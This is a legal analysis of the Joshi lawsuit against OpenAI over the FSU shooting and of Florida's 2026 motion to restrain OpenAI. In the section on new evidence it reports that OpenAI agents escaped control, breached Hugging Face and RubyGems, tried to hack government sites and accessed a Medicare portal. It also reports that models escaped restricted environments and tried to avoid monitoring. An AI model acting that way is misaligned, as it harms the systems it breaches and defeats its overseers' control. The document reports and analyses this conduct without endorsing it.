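Joshi's argument is stronger if she focuses on what ChatGPT did rather than what OpenAI failed to report. She alleges that ChatGPT helped Ikner prepare. If it did, OpenAI would be more than a bystander, and the foreseeable-risk rule in *McCain v. Florida Power* would apply. A judge could accept that OpenAI must design ChatGPT not to help with an attack, without requiring the company to report its users to the police.

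*Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997) also helps Joshi. The Florida Supreme Court held that a store could be liable for selling a rifle to an intoxicated man who then shot his former girlfriend, even though the shooting was his own crime. But the sales clerk dealt with the customer face to face, while Joshi must show that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that Ikner was dangerous. OpenAI could also argue that negligent entrustment covers physical objects such as guns and cars, not access to an online service.

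Joshi's other basis for a duty is much weaker. She argues that OpenAI's nonprofit parent voluntarily took responsibility for everyone's safety by adopting a mission to benefit "all of humanity". Florida courts can hold a defendant to a task it has taken on, as the state Supreme Court did in *Clay Electric v. Johnson* (2003), but the company in that case had agreed to a specific job, maintaining streetlights in a particular place. A duty based on a mission statement would have almost no limits, and there is no sign that Chabba relied on OpenAI's.

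The lawsuits over the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have stronger evidence of knowledge, because OpenAI had banned the attacker's account for violent content months earlier. It had not told the police. Tim Marple, who used to work on detecting threats at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2026) that this failure did not surprise him and that the law should make companies report such users. Joshi alleges that OpenAI should have flagged Ikner's account before the attack, but not that it did so.

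She proposes that ChatGPT pass risky conversations to a human moderator, who could decide whether to contact the police. OpenAI announced in August 2025, four months after the shooting, that it was already doing something similar by sending some conversations about harming others to human reviewers. The difficulty is the number of false alarms. If ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of them, reviewers would have to look at 5,000 innocent people's conversations every week. A less sensitive system would intrude on fewer people but be more likely to miss someone who, like Ikner, never announced a plan.

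If OpenAI did have a duty, Joshi would still need to prove that ChatGPT's answers were a substantial cause of her husband's death. FOX 35 noted that it is unclear how much, if at all, the answers influenced Ikner. Some of the advice described in her complaint was about a weapon that failed to fire, which makes this harder to prove. Ikner could say what influenced him, but he has a right not to incriminate himself and is unlikely to testify in a civil case before his murder trial.

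If Joshi wins on these points, OpenAI might have to pay all of her compensatory damages, even if a jury thought Ikner was far more to blame. Under *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a negligent company in Florida generally cannot reduce what it owes by shifting part of the blame to an intentional attacker.

### The First Amendment defense

OpenAI also relies on the First Amendment. In October, Joshi responded that the amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

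Courts have usually protected publishers and broadcasters when someone copies a crime from a book or film. In *Zamora v. CBS* (1979), a federal judge in Florida dismissed a suit by a teenager who had killed his neighbor and blamed years of violent television. ChatGPT's answers differ from a broadcast because ChatGPT wrote them for one user in response to his questions.

*Braun v. Soldier of Fortune* (1992) may be the most important precedent, because the Eleventh Circuit decided it and Walker has to follow that court. The magazine had printed an advertisement from a mercenary offering his services as a "gun for hire", and a customer hired him to commit a murder. The Eleventh Circuit upheld damages against the magazine. It held that the First Amendment allows a publisher to be held liable for negligence if the advertisement itself makes it apparent, without any need to investigate, that there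 is a substantial danger to the public.

If Walker applied a similar test, the First Amendment question would closely resemble the foreseeability question. OpenAI would say that no single answer made the danger apparent. Joshi would say that the company should judge each answer in light of the earlier conversations, which its system had already processed. *Braun* is an imperfect precedent for her because it concerned commercial advertising, which gets less protection than most speech.

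She could also cite *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a federal appeals court allowed families to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, and OpenAI will not concede that.

Judge Conway's ruling in the Character.AI case gives Joshi some support, but it was provisional, though the title of Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) makes it sound final. FIRE, a free speech group, supported an early appeal on the First Amendment question in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), but Conway did not allow one.

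*US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle* (Miller, 2026) noted that the Tumbler Ridge suits could give US courts another chance to settle whether conversations with chatbots are protected speech. A court may not need to answer that question in full, because speech that is generally protected can lose that protection when it knowingly helps someone commit a crime, so the harder question in *Joshi* is what counts as knowledge when software writes the answer.

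### Section 230 and text that a chatbot writes

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If one Facebook user defames another, for example, the victim can sue the user but usually not Facebook. The protection does not cover a company's own content, and anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as a provider of it.

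Joshi expected this defense and argued against it in her complaint. She argues that OpenAI created the information it used to train ChatGPT, which is unconvincing because other people wrote most of the text that chatbots learn from. Her stronger argument is that ChatGPT does more than store and display other people's information. It composed a new answer to each of Ikner's questions, which makes OpenAI at least partly responsible for the wording.

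Most signs support her. The two members of Congress who wrote Section 230, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it does not cover generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar during a Supreme Court argument in 2023. None of these statements is binding, and no federal appeals court seems to have decided the question.

The answer could depend on what the chatbot produced. If ChatGPT quotes a paragraph from a website and links to it, OpenAI can plausibly say the website provided the information. A summary of several websites is a less clear case. Personal advice that appears on no website is very hard to describe as someone else's content.

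The summaries of OpenAI's motion in *Joshi* do not mention Section 230, so it is unclear whether the company has invoked it in that case. It did include the defense in its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents. OpenAI has a reason to be cautious about the defense, which is hard to combine with a First Amendment argument. The more OpenAI describes ChatGPT's answers as its own protected speech, the harder it is to argue, as Section 230 requires, that they came from somebody else. It can reduce the conflict by relying on users' right to receive information, as Character Technologies did.

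OpenAI could also raise Section 230 as a defense if Florida prosecutes the company on a charge such as manslaughter. The statute has exceptions for federal criminal law and for some state prosecutions over sex trafficking and prostitution, but not for state criminal law in general.

### What these cases could decide for Florida's civil suit

Each of the proceedings has its own plaintiff or prosecutor, and each requires different proof.

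| Proceeding | Who brings it | Where | Main issue | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution of Ikner | Local state attorney | State court in Tallahassee | Whether Ikner committed the murders | Beyond a reasonable doubt |
| Investigation of OpenAI | Office of Statewide Prosecution | No court unless it brings charges | Whether OpenAI committed a crime | Beyond a reasonable doubt, if there is a trial |
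| Victims' lawsuits | Joshi, Mall, Askins and Gourley | Federal court | Whether OpenAI is liable for particular deaths or injuries | More likely than not |
| Florida's civil suit | Department of Legal Affairs | State court in Highlands County | Whether OpenAI misled or endangered Floridians | More likely than not |

OpenAI could still lose the civil suit if the criminal investigation were dropped, because the standard of proof is lower in the civil suit and most counts do not require criminal intent. A conviction of Ikner would not show that ChatGPT contributed to the shooting, and it might help OpenAI, since prosecutors may use the same chat logs to prove that he planned the attack himself.

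Rulings in the federal lawsuits would be more relevant, especially on whether OpenAI has a duty under Florida law to people its users attack, though they would not bind the Highlands County judge. But if one of the cases reached the Eleventh Circuit and that court asked the Florida Supreme Court to answer that question about duty, the answer would bind every state judge in Florida.

Findings of fact in Joshi's case would not carry over to Florida's either. Florida is not a party to her case, so it could still pursue OpenAI if she lost. If she won, Florida probably could not hold OpenAI to the jury's findings, because Florida courts generally apply such findings only between the parties to the first case.

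If Joshi lost on duty or foreseeability, the ruling would weaken Florida's negligence claims to the extent that they rely on the shooting, but it would not affect the state's claims that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT deceptively or collected children's data without their parents' consent. A broad ruling that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech would hurt Florida more, because it could also limit the state's product liability claims and the orders it can obtain over what ChatGPT says.

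The Highlands County judge has a binding precedent on Section 230. In *Doe v. America Online* (2001), the Florida Supreme Court applied the statute to block a negligence suit over a user who had advertised sexual images of a child in AOL's chat rooms. The decision gives online services broad protection for material that their users supply, so Florida can distinguish it by arguing that OpenAI's own system wrote the answers.

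Evidence may carry over between the cases more easily than rulings. If Joshi's suit survives the motion to dismiss, her lawyers can demand OpenAI's internal documents and question its employees under oath, and Florida could ask for the same material. Records from the criminal investigation could also help the state's civil suit, since the Office of Statewide Prosecution is part of the Department of Legal Affairs, which is the plaintiff. OpenAI would probably object if the state used a criminal subpoena to gather evidence for the civil suit.

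## Florida's request for a temporary injunction

Florida asked for a temporary injunction on September 28, 2026, after Judge Cannon returned its case to Highlands County. Because such an order comes before trial, a judge has to rule on the request with incomplete evidence.

### What the state wants

According to Rohrer's *Florida Attorney General Seeks Halt to OpenAI Development* (2026), Florida asked the court to make OpenAI stop:

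- developing AI models without independent safety mechanisms;
- letting minors use ChatGPT;
- having ChatGPT solicit engagement from users;
- giving ChatGPT "human" attributes;
- "falsely advertising ChatGPT as safe, accurate, or reliable".

Florida also asks the court to stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards, according to Stan. She reports that the requested ban on minors would apply in Florida, and that the state's objection to ChatGPT's human attributes includes its use of first-person language. The request covers Altman as well as the company, Law360 reported.

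The requested injunction would halt development only if OpenAI had no acceptable guardrails in place. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), which reposts part of an Ars Technica report, quotes the condition as "third-party approved safety guardrails", so an outside body would have to approve the safeguards, not just review them. Press reports do not explain who that body would be, what standard it would apply, or whether an update to an existing model would count as a new model.

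Some early coverage wrongly called the motion an emergency request, including Sutton (2026), *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, and an article that Walker and Lotz later corrected. Florida's rules let a judge issue a temporary injunction without hearing from the defendant, but only if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable injury. There is no sign that the state asked the judge to do this.

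### How the motion differs from the June complaint

In June, the Florida Attorney General's Office said the state was seeking damages and an end to the deceptive and dangerous practices alleged in its complaint. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) begins its list of the state's requests with an order to comply with Florida's consumer protection law. Tech Newsday's *Florida sues OpenAI, accusing company of putting growth ahead of safety* mentions requests for stricter limits on minors' data and stronger warnings. None of these summaries includes a request to limit the development of new models.

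| Subject | June complaint | September motion |
|---|---|---|
| New models | No reported request to limit development | No development without independent guardrails |
| Use by minors | Stricter limits on data and stronger warnings | No ChatGPT for minors in Florida |
| Data from children under 13 | Compliance with COPPA's main duties | Parental consent and other safeguards |
| Safety claims | An end to deceptive practices | No false claims that ChatGPT is safe, accurate or reliable |
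| Humanlike design | Alleged to be unfair and deceptive | No first-person language or other human attributes |

On advertising and young children's data, Florida mostly requests the same measures it already wanted at the end of the case, but sooner. The ban on minors goes much further than better age checks, and the limit on development is new.

This difference could matter because a temporary injunction is supposed to protect the court's ability to grant the final remedy, so it should normally be an order of the same kind. In *De Beers Consolidated Mines v. United States* (1945), the US Supreme Court overturned an order that froze companies' assets during an antitrust case, because the assets had nothing to do with the final relief the government could win. Florida's courts do not have to follow that decision on matters of their own procedure, but OpenAI can make the same argument.

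Florida's complaint does provide some basis for the new request. It listed human extinction among ChatGPT's risks in June, and its public nuisance count asks the court to end the nuisance. Florida could also amend the complaint to include the recent incidents involving OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

### Florida's test, and the advantage it gives the state

The Florida Supreme Court set out the usual test for a temporary injunction in *Department of Health v. Florigrow* (2021). A plaintiff must show that it is substantially likely to win, that there would be irreparable harm without the injunction, that there is no adequate remedy at law (usually meaning that money would not be enough), and that the injunction would serve the public interest. Jimerson Firm's *What Is a Temporary Injunction and When Can a Business Get One* (2026) uses a slightly different version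 from the appeals court decision in *Data Payment Systems v. Caso* (2018). That version combines irreparable harm and the lack of an adequate remedy into one condition, and adds a comparison of the harm each side would suffer.

A government enforcing the law has less to prove. In *Metropolitan Dade County v. O'Brien* (1995), a Florida appeals court held that judges presume irreparable harm and ignore other possible remedies when a government seeks an injunction under its police power (its general power to protect public health, safety and welfare). FDUTPA also expressly allows the state to seek an injunction against anyone who is violating it or is likely to.

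For its consumer protection claims, Florida therefore mainly has to show that it is likely to win and that the order would benefit the public. The presumption fits the negligence and product liability claims less well, because Florida uses them to seek damages that an injured person could also seek. The public nuisance claim is closer to an ordinary use of the police power, but Florida would still have to show that a nuisance probably exists.

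Florida may also avoid posting a bond. A private plaintiff must normally put up money to compensate the defendant if the injunction proves wrong, but judges can waive this requirement for the state, according to a court brief published by Docket Alarm. Without a bond, OpenAI would have little prospect of recovering its losses if an appeals court later overturned the order.

The judge would have to give reasons for an injunction and describe in reasonable detail what it forbids. Either side could appeal immediately to the Sixth District Court of Appeal, which covers Highlands County. An appeal by OpenAI would not automatically suspend the order.

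### The new evidence

Most of the evidence in the complaint is about conversations with ChatGPT, but in the motion Florida relies heavily on incidents involving OpenAI's agents, which it says have repeatedly escaped the company's control. Its examples include a breach of Hugging Face (an American company that hosts AI models), an attack on the RubyGems coding service, attempts to hack US government websites, and unauthorized access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal.

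Florida also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, far more than the dozens publicly known. In some, models had escaped their restricted environments or tried to avoid monitoring. The incidents vary in severity and involve more than one company. Walker and Lotz noted that most of those investigated so far were not known to have caused real-world harm.

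The state's other new evidence is warnings from people in the industry. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September, warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and said he did not think OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Florida also cites former OpenAI researcher Jacob Coxon, an OpenAI essay called "An Alien Mind", and an open letter from 1,300 AI industry employees. The essay and the letter both supported enforced slowdowns if necessary.

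Florida wrote that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast," according to Stan. The image comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him up so that he can hear the Sirens without steering toward them.

OpenAI's own statements are useful evidence because a court can usually consider what an opposing party has said, even outside court. Christiano's warning may fall under that rule because he is on the board, but Coxon had left the company and would probably have to testify. Still, supporting a slowdown organized by the government does not mean agreeing that a judge should restrict one company while its competitors continue.

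These incidents also provide little evidence about whether ChatGPT harms children. On that subject, Florida repeated Imran Ahmed's "no guardrails" remark, which predates OpenAI's parental controls and age prediction. The remark therefore supports Florida's claims about the past better than its claim that children need an urgent order now.

### OpenAI's response and the state of the motion

OpenAI's only reported response is a statement to the press. Spokesman Drew Pusateri told Walker and Lotz that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". He said OpenAI wanted to work with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

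No written opposition, hearing or ruling had been reported by December 5, 2026. The last dated news report on the motion appears to be Rohrer's, from September 29. The court could have scheduled a hearing without publicity, but an order stopping OpenAI from developing models would almost certainly have made the news.

OpenAI may argue that there is no emergency because Florida waited almost four months after suing to ask for the injunction, although the case was in federal court for up to ten weeks of that period. The Eleventh Circuit held in *Wreal v. Amazon* (2016) that an unexplained five-month delay could defeat a request for a preliminary injunction, the federal equivalent of a temporary one. Florida can reply that several of the most serious agent incidents came to light only in August and September. That is a good answer for the request about new models, but not for the ban on minors,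 since Florida had most of its evidence about children in June.

### Applying the test to each request

Florida probably has its best chance of a useful order on safety advertising. FDUTPA covers misleading advertising directly, and OpenAI could change its marketing without changing ChatGPT. But an order against "falsely" calling ChatGPT safe would largely repeat the statute and leave the company to guess which statements to remove. The judge could instead ban specific claims, such as that ChatGPT keeps teenagers safe by default, if the state shows they are probably misleading.

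COPPA gives Florida a clear legal standard for its claim about young children's data, but the state has had little time to obtain the internal records it probably needs to prove OpenAI's actual knowledge of children's ages. An order limited to children whose age the company knows would be easier to grant. But it would add little to what federal law already requires, so it would help Florida only slightly, without burdening OpenAI much.

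**Use by minors.** The possible harm includes a child's death, which money cannot make up for. But the proposed remedy is very broad. It would treat a 17-year-old asking for help with algebra the same as a 12-year-old asking about self-harm, even if a parent had agreed. To exclude minors, OpenAI would probably have to check adults' ages too. The judge could instead reduce the risk by ordering OpenAI to strengthen its existing teen settings, age checks and alerts to parents.

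Florida would have to show that ChatGPT's humanlike behavior and the features that encourage engagement are probably unfair or deceptive, and the experiment by Fang and colleagues gives it only mixed support. The request is also hard to turn into a clear order, because a follow-up question can prolong a conversation but can also help a chatbot find out what someone needs. A requirement to remind users regularly that ChatGPT is software would be easier to enforce than a ban on the word "I".

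Florida faces the greatest difficulty with new models because it has to identify a law that developing one probably breaks. FDUTPA's definition of trade covers advertising, offering and distributing goods or services. Training a model that nobody can yet buy or use does not clearly fit that definition, even if the company plans to sell the model later.

The state therefore relies on public nuisance and calls OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man". It argues that only luck has kept one of the company's agents from shutting down a power grid or contaminating a water supply, which concedes that neither has happened. Courts can stop a threatened nuisance, but they usually want the harm to be reasonably certain, and none of the incidents described in press accounts clearly involved a target in Florida.

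A judge could still take the danger seriously without being sure it will happen, because even a small chance of an enormous and permanent harm can justify precautions. The harder question is whether a court is the right institution to choose them. It would have to decide which models to cover and how much risk is acceptable, and no Florida statute answers either question. The appeals court raised the same objection in *Penelas*, the gun case.

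Shortly before Florida filed the motion, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training on its most capable models until it had additional safeguards and "alignment improvements", meaning changes that make models more reliably do what people intend. Florida wants a pause that a court can enforce because OpenAI can end a voluntary one whenever it chooses. OpenAI could have used its pause to argue that an order was unnecessary, but the pause also makes it harder for the company to argue that any interruption would be intolerable.

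### Whether a Highlands County judge can restrain work in California

The court's location in a small county is not a serious obstacle. Florida's circuit courts can issue orders that apply beyond their own counties, and a court with jurisdiction over a company can generally give it orders about what it does elsewhere. In *Steele v. Bulova Watch* (1952), the US Supreme Court allowed a federal court in Texas to hear a trademark case against a Texan who made fake Bulova watches in Mexico. The Court said that a court may order people under its jurisdiction to act, or stop acting, outside its territory.

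OpenAI can first contest the Florida court's jurisdiction over it. If the company sells subscriptions to Floridians and collects their data, claims about those activities have a strong connection to the state, while claims about work in California on a model that no Floridian has used have a much weaker connection. OpenAI could therefore accept the court's jurisdiction over claims about its advertising in Florida and still contest its jurisdiction over claims about the development of new models.

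Altman has a stronger objection to jurisdiction than the company does. But dismissing him might make little practical difference to an injunction, because under Florida's rules an order against a company also binds officers who receive notice of it.

Even if the court has power over OpenAI, Florida law may not apply to everything the company does. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that a state cannot punish a company for conduct that was lawful where it took place. The case was about punitive damages, not injunctions, but it raises the same concern about one state governing conduct in another. FDUTPA may set a similar limit, because injunctions under it apply throughout Florida unless the court orders otherwise.

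Florida could answer with *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, nearly all of which were raised outside California. The Supreme Court upheld the law and rejected the idea that a state law is usually invalid just because it has large effects in other states. But California's law regulated sales within the state and did not order farmers elsewhere to stop raising pigs.

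This suggests that a narrower request would be much easier to defend. The court could stop OpenAI from offering new models in Florida without independent guardrails but let it keep developing them. That order would protect Floridians from a defective version of ChatGPT. It would do little about an agent that escaped during internal testing, so it would not resolve the concern about catastrophic risk that Florida now emphasizes heavily.

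### Free speech limits

OpenAI already relies on the First Amendment in the lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting. That defense could be stronger against an injunction, because courts are especially suspicious of orders that stop speech in advance. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the US Supreme Court struck down a public nuisance law that state officials had used to close a newspaper that accused them of corruption.

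That precedent would not protect misleading advertising. It would matter more if the judge banned all claims that ChatGPT is reliable, because some might be true. For example, if ChatGPT can check spelling reliably, saying so should not become illegal because it is unreliable at diagnosing illness.

Banning minors from ChatGPT would limit what they can read and ask, as well as what OpenAI can provide. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. But in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it allowed Texas to require age checks on pornographic websites. Florida has a harder case than Texas did because most of what ChatGPT offers is legal for children to see.

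The state can also cite a November 2025 Eleventh Circuit ruling that let it enforce a law restricting children's social media accounts while an appeal continued. But Florida's legislature had chosen the ages, the services and the role of parents in that law, whereas the attorney general now wants a judge to make those choices for one company.

The request about first-person language is the clearest attempt to control ChatGPT's words. Florida could defend it as a product safety rule, and Judge Conway's ruling in *Garcia* gives that argument some provisional support. A limit on development is different because training a model looks more like conduct than expression. OpenAI could still argue that a state should not be able to suppress speech by stopping a company from building the system that produces it.

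### Federal policy on state AI rules

Trump's December 2025 executive order, which favors a light national standard over state AI laws, is more a political problem for Florida than a legal defense for OpenAI. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, but Congress can override one by statute, and a federal agency can do so through a valid rule made under a statute.

In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Walker and Lotz described Florida's motion as a test of how far states can go while the federal government declines to enact guardrails.

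The executive order called for a draft law that would override conflicting state AI rules but leave lawful child safety protections in place. That exception supports Florida's requests about children, at least as a matter of policy. FDUTPA is also a general consumer law that applies to car dealers as well as chatbot companies, so enforcing it against false advertising does not create a new AI rule.

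The limit on development is much closer to what the administration wants to prevent. If judges in several states each required a different outside body to approve new models, OpenAI might need approval from all of those bodies before it could train one. Pusateri's complaint about rules for "just one company" raises a related concern. Restraining only OpenAI could shift development to competitors without making it safer, and Florida's evidence includes incidents at Anthropic.

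### What independent guardrails would add

OpenAI has accepted more outside scrutiny since Florida filed the motion. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations that study the behavior or inner workings of AI models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish its findings independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

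OpenAI is also one of six companies that signed voluntary commitments with Trump on September 29, the day after Florida's motion. In those commitments, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

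| | Embedded assessors | White House auditors | Florida's guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Agreements with OpenAI | Voluntary commitments | Court order |
| Companies covered | OpenAI | Six companies | OpenAI |
| Power to stop development | None reported | None reported | Yes, by withholding approval |
| Penalty for refusing | Mainly damage to reputation | Mainly political pressure | Contempt of court |

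Florida's proposal would mainly add a veto. An assessor can now publish a worrying report, but OpenAI can still decide to continue. Under the proposal, OpenAI could not develop a model until a third party had approved the safeguards, and a judge could fine the company for ignoring this condition.

A veto would also change the assessors' job. METR or Apollo Research might be willing to criticize a model but not to certify it as safe, particularly if families could later sue over the decision. OpenAI might favor a lenient approver if it chose and paid one, but if the state did so, OpenAI could object that a political opponent controlled its business. It is also unclear whether any of the four organizations has agreed to study how ChatGPT treats lonely teenagers, which is a different problem from an agent breaking into a government website.

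OpenAI can cite the new arrangements to argue that independent reviewers are already at work and a court order would be redundant. Florida can argue that OpenAI has now shown outside review is practical, much as it used Meta's settlement with other states to argue that Meta could verify ages.

A judge looking for a compromise could require OpenAI to keep its assessors, give them the access they need and send their findings to the court. The FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook is a rough precedent. It required an independent assessor to review the company's privacy program every two years, but Facebook agreed to that order. To impose a similar order on OpenAI before trial, the Highlands County judge would have to find that Florida was likely to prove a violation that outside assessments would help correct.
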